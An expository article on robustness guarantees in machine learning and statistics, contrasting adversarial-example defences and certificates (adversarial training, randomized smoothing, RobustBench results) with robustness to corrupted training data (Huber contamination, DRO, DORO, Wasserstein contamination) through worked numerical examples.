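The search in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so r was 8/255. They took seven steps of size 2 on the same scale, which added seven gradient computations to every update.

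Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that if x′ is the worst point in the ball, changing the weights to lower the loss at x′ also lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply, since their networks are not smooth functions and the search finds only an approximate maximum. They support the method with experiments instead. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and it ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. This suggests that gradient methods won't find a point with a much higher loss, but isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist.

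Some versions that used less compute failed. When training took one large step instead of several small ones and the radius was large, the networks learned to handle only the images that step produced and had no resistance to a longer search. Small networks trained against the full search ended up assigning every image to the same class, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

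The larger CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

### Measured accuracy, certificates and bounds on the robust risk

The network was the same in both tests, and only the search was longer. Accuracy under a known attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for the tested images. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a stronger attack might also succeed on images where this one failed.

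Mądry and colleagues give an example of a weak attack. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At any radius above 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The reported accuracy was higher only because the paper's one-step attack failed to produce such changes.

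A certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. The inequality for linear classifiers provides one. For neural networks, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes between exact and conservative methods. An exact method determines whether any perturbation within r changes the prediction. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the prediction is safe. At the time, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes), which was too few for large photographs.

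"Robust" can also mean a bound on the robust risk, which is a claim about the whole population of inputs. A low worst-case loss on the training images does not establish such a bound. Wang and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which robust accuracy was 97% on the training images and 47% on the test images.

Certificates for a fresh test sample do provide a lower bound for robust accuracy on P. For one small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, researchers could prove that 32.24% of predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set were both right and safe at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. No future attack of that size can push its test-set accuracy below that figure. The leaderboard's attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on those images lies between the two numbers. If the 10,000 test images are random draws from P, a standard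 binomial calculation shows with 99% confidence that robust accuracy on P is at least 31%. This is a weak guarantee, and the network is right about only 44.73% of unaltered images.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues found a way to obtain certificates for networks of any size. They start with an arbitrary classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f returns most often when one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. Let p₁ be the probability of that class under the noise, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

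certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Suppose the adversary moves x by δ. Nothing is known about f except that it returns the top class with probability p₁ when the noise is centred on x. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that returns the top class least often around x + δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability falls from p₁ to

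Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ. This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which is what the formula gives when p₂ = 1 − p₁. Since the linear classifier is a possible f, no larger radius can be valid for every f with these probabilities.

If f is linear, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the three-coordinate example, the prediction stays the same under noise with σ = 0.5 about 83% of the time, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.83) = 0.48, the same as before.

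For a neural network, p₁ has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network. They used a lower confidence limit for p₁, so each certified radius is valid with 99.9% confidence, and they abstained when the limit did not exceed 1/2. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this maximum but also hides more of the image. They trained the base network on noisy images because it has to classify them.

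On a sample of 500 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed network was both right and certified at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for 49%. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. The radius is small for pictures of that size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so an adversary who spreads a Euclidean change of 0.5 evenly can alter each one by only a third of a brightness step out of 255. A change of 4/255 in every coordinate, which leaderboards for ImageNet allow, has a Euclidean length of 6.1. The 49% is therefore not comparable with the leaderboard scores. (Smoothing over training labels, as in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), gives a different certificate, against mislabelled training data.)

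### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most published scores are accuracies under attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. If someone finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy further, RobustBench also records the lower score. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 score on this stricter measure was 73.71% at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, achieved by a network whose training data included 300 million synthetic images.

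A competing entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design reduces this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks entries by the AutoAttack column, so it puts MeanSparse first. Other defences have lost far more. One network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with images made to fool the model it was based on, and four published defences on the same leaderboard score below 2%.

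Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% for a transformer, again with synthetic training images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They measured this themselves with AutoAttack. RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026, and a tailored attack might lower the figure.

The highest published score on ImageNet still seems to come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024), which scaled adversarial training up to a dataset of about a billion web images. Its largest model beat the previous record under the maximum norm by 11.4 percentage points.

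| Data and maximum-norm radius | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, as RobustBench now scores it | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
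| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang et al. | 83.9% | 71.0% |

So even the best models fail on at least a quarter of the images, at radii where the change is hard to see. Robust models are also usually less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. For most of the CIFAR-10 models he had to use a similar design as the baseline, but the average loss was about the same (7.9 points) for those with an exact match.

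### The choice of perturbation set

Each of these scores is for one norm and one radius. The norm ball is a stand-in for the set of pictures that look the same to a person, but it leaves out many harmless changes, and Mądry and colleagues called for better notions of similarity. If a camera moves slightly and a stop sign shifts by one pixel, the values along its edges can change by far more than 8/255. A ball large enough to include such shifts would also contain pictures that no longer show a stop sign.

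Robustness in one norm carries over to others only in part. Wang et al.'s ImageNet model scores 71.0% under the maximum norm, but 46.7% in their test that limits the sum of all the changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint, reports that taking the worst result over several norms lowers the accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 models by an average of 23.5 points. The size of that drop is uncertain, because some of the preprint's reference data do not match the RobustBench leaderboard. For example, the preprint lists a robust accuracy of 64.58% for one of the ten models, while the leaderboard lists 60.73%.

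Certificates have the same limitation. Cohen and colleagues proved that if all one knows about f is its class probabilities under Gaussian noise, the perturbations that smoothing can certify form exactly a Euclidean ball.

### Certificates for a model with corrupted training data

Adversarial training also relies on a clean training sample. It minimizes the worst-case loss on that sample, which is meant to keep the robust risk under P low too. If an attacker has replaced 1,000 of the 100,000 road-sign photographs, the procedure trains the model to give the attacker's labels to the replacements and to perturbed versions of them.

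A certificate needs no such assumption. The linear formula takes w as given, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds however f was trained. Corrupted training data may produce a different model, perhaps one with smaller certified radii, but a certificate for that model is still true. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the radius, and that prediction can be wrong.

Suppose corrupted data had changed the first weight in the linear example from 2 to −1, giving w = (−1, −1, 0.5). The score of x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) is then −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.7, and the classifier returns −1 although the correct label is +1. The absolute weights sum to 2.5, so no maximum-norm perturbation smaller than 0.7/2.5 = 0.28 can change this answer. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier will be wrong about every input less than 0.28 from x in maximum norm whose true label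 is +1.

The same can happen with smoothing. If poisoned photographs have led a network to classify a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign with 90% probability under noise with σ = 0.5, the certified radius for "speed limit" is 0.64, the same as for a correct answer with that probability. A test on clean, correctly labelled photographs would expose the error if they included such a sign. On the road there is no label to compare with, and neither the prediction nor its radius would show that the answer is wrong.

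## Why are the two confused, and does it matter who moves first?

A buyer who hears that a model's predictions are certifiably robust may well assume that the claim covers the training data too. The two guarantees are confused partly because researchers use the same words, and even the same symbol, for both. They are also confused because both lead to problems in which someone minimizes a loss that an adversary tries to maximize, and it is easy to write down such a problem without noticing when the adversary acts.

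### Shared words and a shared symbol

The term "distributional robustness" has changed meaning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Huber, who coined it in 1981 for methods that make good decisions "in the presence of outlier data points". Today it mostly brings to mind distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which means choosing a decision to minimize the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the observed one. Blanchet and colleagues describe DRO as a hedge against changes that happen after the decision, so the term now usually refers to handling future changes rather than bad data.

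"Statistically robust" has two meanings in recent papers. Wang and colleagues use it for networks whose average loss is low when random noise alters their test inputs. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, call their method a "statistically robust estimator" because it tolerates outliers in the training sample. They also describe cleaning the training data "to achieve a robust classifier", which most readers of work on adversarial examples would understand differently.

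The word "adversarial" is also ambiguous. In their review of DRO and robust statistics, Blanchet and colleagues imagine an adversary who generates the sample "in an adversarial fashion". The review also uses "adversarial deployment settings" to mean those in which malicious actors attack a model after training. When someone calls a method adversarially robust, it helps to ask which adversary they mean.

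The review also uses ε both for the share of bad observations in Huber's model and for a limit on the distance between two distributions, which can be a Wasserstein distance. These are different quantities, since converting the ten thermometer readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies a Wasserstein limit by 1.8 but leaves a share of 0.1 unchanged.

### Taxonomies that keep the stages apart

Security researchers had separated the two problems before anyone used the term "adversarial example". *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considers a system that learns to tell normal network traffic from intrusions. The paper calls an attack causative if it alters the training process through the training data, and exploratory if it probes the learner for weaknesses without altering training. It also classifies attacks by the attacker's aim in two ways. The attacker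 may care about one particular intrusion or any intrusion, and may want to slip something past the detector (an integrity attack) or cause so many errors that the operator switches it off (an availability attack).

An attacker who wants to get a known exploit past the detector can act during training or after it. He can feed the detector training traffic that makes it classify the exploit as normal, or he can probe the finished detector until he finds a version of the exploit that it lets through. Both are integrity attacks, and in both cases the operator sees an intrusion labelled as normal. People may also confuse the two problems because the operator can't tell from the error when the attack took place.

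Barreno and colleagues also matched defences to stages, in a section they describe as speculative. Against causative attacks they suggested regularization, which penalizes complex models and so limits how much individual data points can influence the fit. Against exploratory attacks they suggested hiding information from the attacker. For some targeted attacks at either stage, they proposed randomizing the decision boundary. Their heading for regularization is "Robustness", so in 2006 they used the word for the training-time defence, whereas many machine learning researchers would now assume the opposite.

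The stages are harder to separate when a system keeps training while in use. If the detector retrains every night on the day's traffic, the attacker's packet is a test input when it arrives and a training point by the next morning, so a single packet can be part of both kinds of attack. Barreno and colleagues warn that such continuous training may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be difficult to detect.

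*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference taxonomy. It classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur, and it covers evasion (attacks on a trained model's inputs) and poisoning in separate sections with separate mitigations. But its executive summary uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand all the attacks in the report, including those that extract private information. A reader who skips the taxonomy could easily conclude that robustness is one property.

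### Distributionally robust optimization

DRO deserves a closer look because it resembles both problems. In symbols, the statistician solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ],

where B is the set of distributions that she wants to guard against and E_Q is the expectation when z comes from Q. Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. B then contains every demand distribution with that mean and variance.

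Modern versions usually let B contain all distributions within some distance of the sample's empirical distribution. The distance determines what the imagined adversary can do. Under a φ-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points, he can only change the weights of the observed points. Under a Wasserstein distance, he can move the points themselves. If B contains exactly the distributions he can produce by moving each training input by at most r, adversarial training tries to solve the DRO problem.

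Huber's 1964 theorem also minimizes a worst case, but his adversary corrupts the data that the estimator receives, while the DRO adversary changes the population on which the statistician will incur her loss. The methods overlap too. Blanchet and colleagues show that ridge regression and the LASSO, two standard forms of regularization, solve DRO problems for suitable choices of B. Regularization, which Barreno and colleagues proposed as a defence against bad training data, can therefore also be interpreted as a hedge against changes after training.

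### Before or after the decision

Blanchet and colleagues argue that the two fields differ fundamentally because the players move in a different order. They start from three distributions: the clean population, the population the observed sample comes from, and the population the model is used on. Ordinary statistics assumes all three are the same.

In DRO, the observed sample comes from the clean population, but θ may be used on a different one. The statistician sees the data and picks θ, and then nature picks the worst environment for that θ. The statistician cannot change θ afterward, so she chooses it to minimize the maximum loss over possible environments.

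In robust statistics, the population in use is the clean one, and the sample is what may be wrong. Nature has already acted when the statistician sees the data. She can look for signs of what it did and try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues express this as a second minimization:

min over θ of [ min over Q in C of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] ],

where C is a set of distributions that the clean data might plausibly have had, given the corrupted sample. They call this min-min approach optimistic, because out of all the ways to repair the data, the statistician chooses the one that lets her model fit best.

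### Nine zeros and a ten

A small data set shows how far apart the two approaches can be. Suppose a sample consists of nine zeros and a ten, and the loss is the squared error (θ − x)². Each point normally has a weight of 0.1. Now allow any set of weights that sum to 1, as long as no point's weight more than doubles. The ten's weight w can then be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the expected loss is

(1 − w)θ² + w(10 − θ)² = θ² + w(100 − 20θ).

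Ordinary averaging sets w = 0.1 and gives θ = 1. In DRO, the adversary picks w. When θ is below 5, the bracket is positive and he chooses w = 0.2, so the statistician minimizes θ² − 4θ + 20 and gets θ = 2, with a loss of 16. (Any θ of 5 or more has a loss of at least 25.) For the min-min estimate, the statistician picks w herself. She sets it to 0, which removes the value 10 from the sample, and gets θ = 0 with a loss of 0.

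Each of the three estimates is the best for a different future.

| Estimate | Squared loss if the population has no tens | If one value in ten is a ten | If one value in five is a ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-min, θ = 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Mean, θ = 1 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| DRO, θ = 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

If the value of ten was a recording error, the first column of losses applies and DRO does worst. If tens are real and about to become more common, the last column applies and the min-min estimate does worst. The statistician can't tell which is true from the ten numbers alone. She also has to know something about how the data came about and where she will use the estimate.

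The size of the disagreement depends on the loss. Under absolute error, all three methods return 0, because the minimizer is a weighted median and the 10 never gets more than a fifth of the weight.

### Choosing a rule and choosing an estimate

The example also lets us test the claim that the order of moves causes the difference. Suppose the DRO adversary chooses w first and the statistician responds. Her best answer is θ = 10w, which gives a loss of 100w(1 − w). The adversary maximizes this by choosing w = 0.2, so θ is again 2 and the loss is again 16, the same as when the statistician moves first. The order also doesn't matter quite generally when the loss is convex in θ, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

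The estimate changes from 2 to 0 because a minimum replaces the maximum, and the order of moves justifies that replacement only indirectly. In the contamination problem, the statistician wants to do well on the clean population, and the corrupted sample still contains most of the clean data. An optimistic guess about which points are clean is reasonable if the clean points tend to agree with each other and the corrupted ones don't.

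A second difficulty is that Blanchet and colleagues write the contamination problem as a max-min game, in which nature picks the contaminated distribution and the statistician then picks an estimator. Taken literally, this order makes her task too easy. Contamination of 10% can make the two earlier normal distributions, with means −0.14 and 0.14, indistinguishable. If she could choose her estimator after learning what nature had done, she could always answer −0.14 in one case and always answer 0.14 in the other, with zero error. But she must use the same estimator in both cases, and it will be wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them.

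In classical theory, therefore, the statistician chooses the estimator first. When the same review defines the best achievable error rate under contamination, it puts the minimum over estimators outside the maximum over contaminations, as Huber's theorem does. Blanchet and colleagues seem aware of the tension, since they say they introduced the order of moves primarily to motivate the difference between the two kinds of estimator.

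The apparent contradiction goes away if one separates the choice of a rule from the choice of its output.

| Step | Contaminated sample | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The statistician chooses a rule for computing θ | The statistician chooses a rule for computing θ |
| 2 | The adversary corrupts the sample | The rule returns θ from a clean sample |
| 3 | The rule returns θ from the corrupted sample | The adversary changes the population or the inputs |
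| 4 | The model incurs its loss on clean data | The model incurs its loss on changed data |

In both settings, the statistician chooses the rule for computing θ before the adversary acts, so it is right to judge a rule by its worst case in both. The difference is that the adversary contaminates data before θ is fixed but perturbs inputs afterwards. Who moves first therefore depends on whether the statistician's move is choosing the rule or fixing θ.

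Robust estimators withstand an adversary because he can't change 1 − ε of the sample, even if he can predict their output. *Automatic Outlier Rectification* notes that the attacker who corrupts training data does not have access to the specific model that the learner will select. This is true of Huber's adversary, but the adaptive adversary in Hopkins's lecture notes knows the algorithm. If the algorithm is deterministic, he can run it on his corrupted sample and find out exactly which θ it will return.

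The order also looks different for a single prediction, because a deployed classifier labels a picture only after the adversary has altered it. Suppose that on some scale all clean pictures of one sign have the value 0 and all those of another have the value 1. With r = 0.4, a picture at 0.4 can only have started at 0, so a classifier can in effect undo the attack. With r = 0.6, a picture at 0.5 could have started at either value, so no classifier can always be right, which is the same kind of ambiguity as with the two normal distributions. The order of moves alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two guarantees. One also has to say whether the adversary changes the sample that determines θ or the input that the trained model labels.

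### How much optimism is safe?

The min-min approach works only if the statistician restricts what she may treat as clean. Without a restriction, it can go wrong on the sample with 10,000 coordinates, where an adversary placed 10% of the points at (1, 1, …, 1). Suppose the statistician may delete any 10% of the points, and she chooses the deletions and θ together to minimize the average squared distance from θ to the remaining points.

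If she deletes the planted points, the average squared distance is 10,000. If she keeps them and deletes the same number of clean points, the average is at most about 9,880, because the planted points all coincide and add no spread of their own. So the optimistic estimate keeps every planted point. It is about 11 units from the true mean, farther than the ordinary mean, which is 10 units away.

Blanchet and colleagues avoid this problem by admitting only "resilient" distributions to the set C. A distribution is resilient if deleting a small part of it can't shift its mean far, which is the first half of the stability condition that filtering relies on. A data set that still contains the planted points is not resilient, since deleting them would move its mean by 11 units. With this restriction, and with clean data whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, they report that the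 min-min estimate of a mean has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) in large samples. (The review prints log(ε), which is probably a misprint because it would be negative.) That is the best possible worst-case rate for such data, even though the estimate comes from an optimistic computation.

The median is a min-min estimate too, as Jiang and Xie showed in work that the review describes. Give each observation xᵢ a positive weight ωᵢ, require that Σ 1/ωᵢ = n², and minimize

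Σ ωᵢ(θ − xᵢ)²

over both θ and the weights. For a fixed θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|, so distant points count for less. Substituting these weights gives (Σ |θ − xᵢ|)²/n², and the θ that minimizes this is the median. (The weights don't have to sum to 1, so this is slightly more general than picking a distribution Q.)

*Automatic Outlier Rectification* repairs data by moving points instead of reweighting them. The statistician has a limited budget for moves, and the amount a move uses grows more slowly than its distance, for example as the square root. Moving one point by 10 units then uses 3.2, while moving ten points by 1 unit each uses 10, so the budget favours bringing one outlier all the way back over moving every point slightly. If the amount were the square of the distance, the single long move would use 100 and the ten short ones still 10,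 and the method would pull all the points towards each other, both clean and corrupted. On surfaces fitted to option prices, the paper reports an average percentage error 6.3% lower than baseline methods.

Some papers depart from the pattern of using a maximum for later changes and a minimum for earlier ones. *Automatic Outlier Rectification* cites two papers that treat outliers in a min-max form. Conversely, statisticians who work with clean data use the min-min value as the lower end of a confidence interval for the smallest achievable loss, and the DRO value as the upper end. Kuhn and colleagues add that best-case distributions also appear in algorithms that learn by trial and error, where optimism encourages exploration. Readers therefore can't infer the stage of the attack from the formula alone and must check where the paper measures the loss.

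### DRO on data with outliers

In the ten-number example, DRO doubled the weight of the point that a robust statistician would have discarded. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found the same conflict on real data. They wanted classifiers that work well for every demographic group, including small ones, without knowing which group each training example belongs to.

They tested a form of DRO that minimizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share α of the training data. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, its average loss can't exceed the CVaR, because the CVaR is the highest average loss of any share that size. It is also the highest average loss an adversary can produce by multiplying each point's weight by up to 1/α, so the ten-number example is the case α = 1/2. They also tested χ²-DRO, which limits the total squared change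 in the weights instead of capping each weight.

Both methods are vulnerable to outliers, which also tend to have high losses. Under CVaR, outliers that make up a share ε of the data can receive up to ε/α of the total weight. With α = 0.1, a value that Zhai and colleagues used, if 1% of the labels are bad, those examples could receive 10% of the weight.

Zhai and colleagues first experimented on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO loss fell steadily, so the problem wasn't a failure to optimize it. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and repeated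 this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

Removing a fifth of the data by its loss is a rough way to remove outliers, and some of the removed examples were probably just difficult. *Contextures* (2025), which presents the same experiment, concedes that not all of them were outliers. The flipped labels are better evidence because Zhai and colleagues knew those labels had been changed at random.

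Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), treats the training distribution as a Huber mixture and minimizes the DRO loss over all clean distributions that could have produced it with contamination ε. In practice, each training step sorts a batch of examples by loss, ignores the ε fraction with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. A later paper, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), describes a similar filter as an extra "optimistic" layer, which fits the min-min idea.

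For example, take eight zeros, a 5 and a 1,000, and again let each weight at most double. The mean is 100.5, and DRO returns 201. DORO with ε = 0.1 drops the 1,000 and doubles the weight of the 5 among the nine remaining points, from 1/9 to 2/9, so it returns 1.1. This result excludes the most extreme value but still allows for fives being more common in future data.

The gains on real data were smaller. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group on COMPAS and on two larger data sets, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic).

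| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DRO can still help on imperfect data. On CelebA, even plain CVaR raised the worst group's accuracy by more than 12 points. DORO improved on DRO's worst-group accuracy in every row of the results table, but several of the improvements are within the margin of error. The paper states that average accuracy also improved consistently, but adding DORO to χ²-DRO on CelebA lowered it from 83.9% to 82.2%. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to pick the best model, and a user who doesn't know the groups wouldn't have those labels. They tried several ways to choose a model without them and found none satisfactory.

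DORO's effect on stability is clearer. On CelebA, the average accuracy of CVaR varied between rounds of training with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. DORO reduced CVaR's standard deviation to 4.0 points.

Zhai and colleagues also proved that DORO's excess CVaR on the clean population is of order ε^(1−1/(2k)) if the loss has a bounded moment of order 2k, and that no method can do better in general. Mean estimation has the same rate under the corresponding moment condition. As with filtering, ε must be at least the true contamination fraction, which the user doesn't know.

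Setting ε high to be safe can hurt the people DRO was meant to protect, because DORO doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones that the model predicts poorly. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, and several of the experiments used ε = 1%. If that group had the highest losses, DORO could ignore all of its members. In a test of different values of ε, the worst group's accuracy was highest at 0.5% and fell as ε increased beyond that.

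## What if every training point is nudged, or some test points are replaced?

When an adversary acts and what he may do to the data are separate questions. He can replace a few points with anything he likes or move every point slightly, and he can do either before or after training, so there are four problems.

| | A few points replaced | Every point moved slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Contamination: outliers, poisoned labels | Wasserstein contamination: a miscalibrated thermometer |
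| Test data | Arbitrary test points: a spammer's new designs | Test-time perturbation: adversarial examples |

The two famous problems, contamination and adversarial examples, differ in both the timing and the shape of the change, so an effect of the shape can easily be mistaken for an effect of the timing. The other two cases, nudging every training point and replacing some test points, help to separate these effects. They are also realistic, since attackers can make bounded changes to training images, and spammers have no reason to keep their changes small.

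### Small errors in every training point

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, asked how well anyone can estimate a mean when an adversary shifts the data by a Wasserstein-2 distance of at most r. This is the root mean square version of Wasserstein-1:

W₂(P, P′) = the minimum over couplings of √E‖X − X′‖².

(So r limits the typical movement here, not every movement.)

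They proved that the sample mean is exactly minimax for squared error for every r. No other estimator has a smaller worst-case expected squared error, not just up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes only that the clean observations are independent, that their distribution has a fixed but unknown shape centred on the true mean θ, and that the total variance over the d coordinates is at most dσ². It covers three adversaries of increasing strength. For n = 100, σ = 1, d = 1 and r = 0.1, the risks are as follows.

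| What the adversary may do | Smallest possible worst-case risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | dσ²/n | 0.01 |
| Add the same shift to every observation | r² + dσ²/n | 0.02 |
| Shift the distribution, with observations still independent | r² + dσ²/(n − 1), unless r is very small | 0.0201 |
| Coordinate the shifts after seeing the whole sample | (r + σ√(d/n))² | 0.04 |

The 0.04 comes from an attack in which the adversary, who knows θ, calculates the error of the clean sample mean and adds it to every observation. If the clean mean is 0.07 too high, every reading goes up by another 0.07. This doubles the error of the mean and quadruples its square. The error of a clean mean of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the root mean square movement is 0.1, exactly the amount allowed. If no point could ever move by more than 0.1, the worst risk of the mean would be slightly lower,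 at 0.036.

An adversary who must keep the observations independent can't use that attack. When r is below σ√d/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, he does the most damage by stretching every observation away from θ, which makes the mean noisier. Above that threshold, he does more damage by pushing nearly every observation in the same direction.

The sample mean is minimax because nobody can detect the corruption, not because it resists the corruption. As with contamination, some of the error remains however much data there is. If the true mean is either −0.1 or 0.1 and the adversary shifts the data by 0.1 towards zero, the statistician sees a sample from N(0, 1) in both cases. Even with a million observations, the sample mean's risk under this constant shift is just over 0.01.

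### Why one outlier is different

A single outlier, on the other hand, can ruin the mean. Chao and Dobriban call the contrast "intriguing", but one line of algebra explains it:

|mean of X′ − mean of X| ≤ the average of |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ|.

The mean can't move further than the observations move on average. A Wasserstein limit caps that average at r, but a limit on the fraction of contaminated points doesn't, because the replacements can be arbitrarily far away.

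The median has the opposite weakness. With standard normal data and a root mean square limit of 0.1, the adversary can move every point between 0 and 0.42 up to 0.42 and leave the other 84% of a large sample alone. Half of the sample is then at or above 0.42, so the median rises from about 0 to about 0.42.

| Corruption of a large sample from N(0, 1) | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
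|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination, ε = 0.1 | unlimited | 0.14 |
| Every point moves by at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square movement of at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

All three rows describe corrupted training data, but the better estimator changes from the median to the mean. So how the data is corrupted matters, even when the corruption happens at the same stage.

The result extends beyond means. For linear regression with fixed inputs and shifted outcomes, Chao and Dobriban show that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for prediction error. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, Dobriban (2025) reports a similar result for estimating a probability density at a point. He and Chao had left this problem open, and he solved it with considerable help from GPT-5 Pro. Standard kernel smoothing, which averages over nearby observations, achieves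 the best possible rate if the smoothing window widens once r is large enough to dominate the chance error.

The mean is not always the right choice, though. If the data are uniform on an interval of length 1, the best estimator of its centre on clean data is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. For n = 100, its expected squared error is about 17 times smaller than that of the mean. But an adversary with a root mean square limit of r = 0.1 can move the smallest observation down by 1 if he leaves the others unchanged, and this moves the midpoint by 0.5. Chao and Dobriban therefore use the midpoint when r is below roughly 1/n and the mean when it is larger. They have not shown that this is optimal for r near that threshold.

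Estimating a covariance matrix takes more work. In *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, Liu and Loh (2021) fit a model by training a neural network to distinguish data simulated from the model from the observed sample, and choosing the model parameters that make this hardest. For normal data, the method achieves the best possible rate in many problems under Wasserstein-1 contamination if training finds the optimum, which nobody can guarantee. They also cite earlier work showing that a related estimator is not optimal under Huber contamination.

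### Hampel's measures of small errors

Statisticians had thought about small errors in every observation long before anyone wrote about Wasserstein contamination. In 1974, Hampel defined the local-shift sensitivity, which describes what happens when an observation moves from x to a nearby point y, for example because someone rounded it. It is the steepest slope of the influence function:

the largest value of |IF(y) − IF(x)| / |y − x| over all x ≠ y.

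Moving one of n observations from x to y changes the estimate by about (IF(y) − IF(x))/n, so a finite local-shift sensitivity means small movements have proportionally small effects. For the standard normal distribution, the three familiar estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity (one distant outlier) | Local-shift sensitivity (one small movement) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | 1 |
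| Huber's, k = 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Median | 1.25 | unlimited |

The median's influence function jumps from −1.25 to +1.25 at the centre, so moving an observation slightly across the centre has the same effect as moving it far across. Although its entry is "unlimited", the median can't move by more than 0.1 if no observation moves by more than 0.1. Huber's estimator looks like a sensible choice when you expect both kinds of error, since neither of its values is much above the best in its column.

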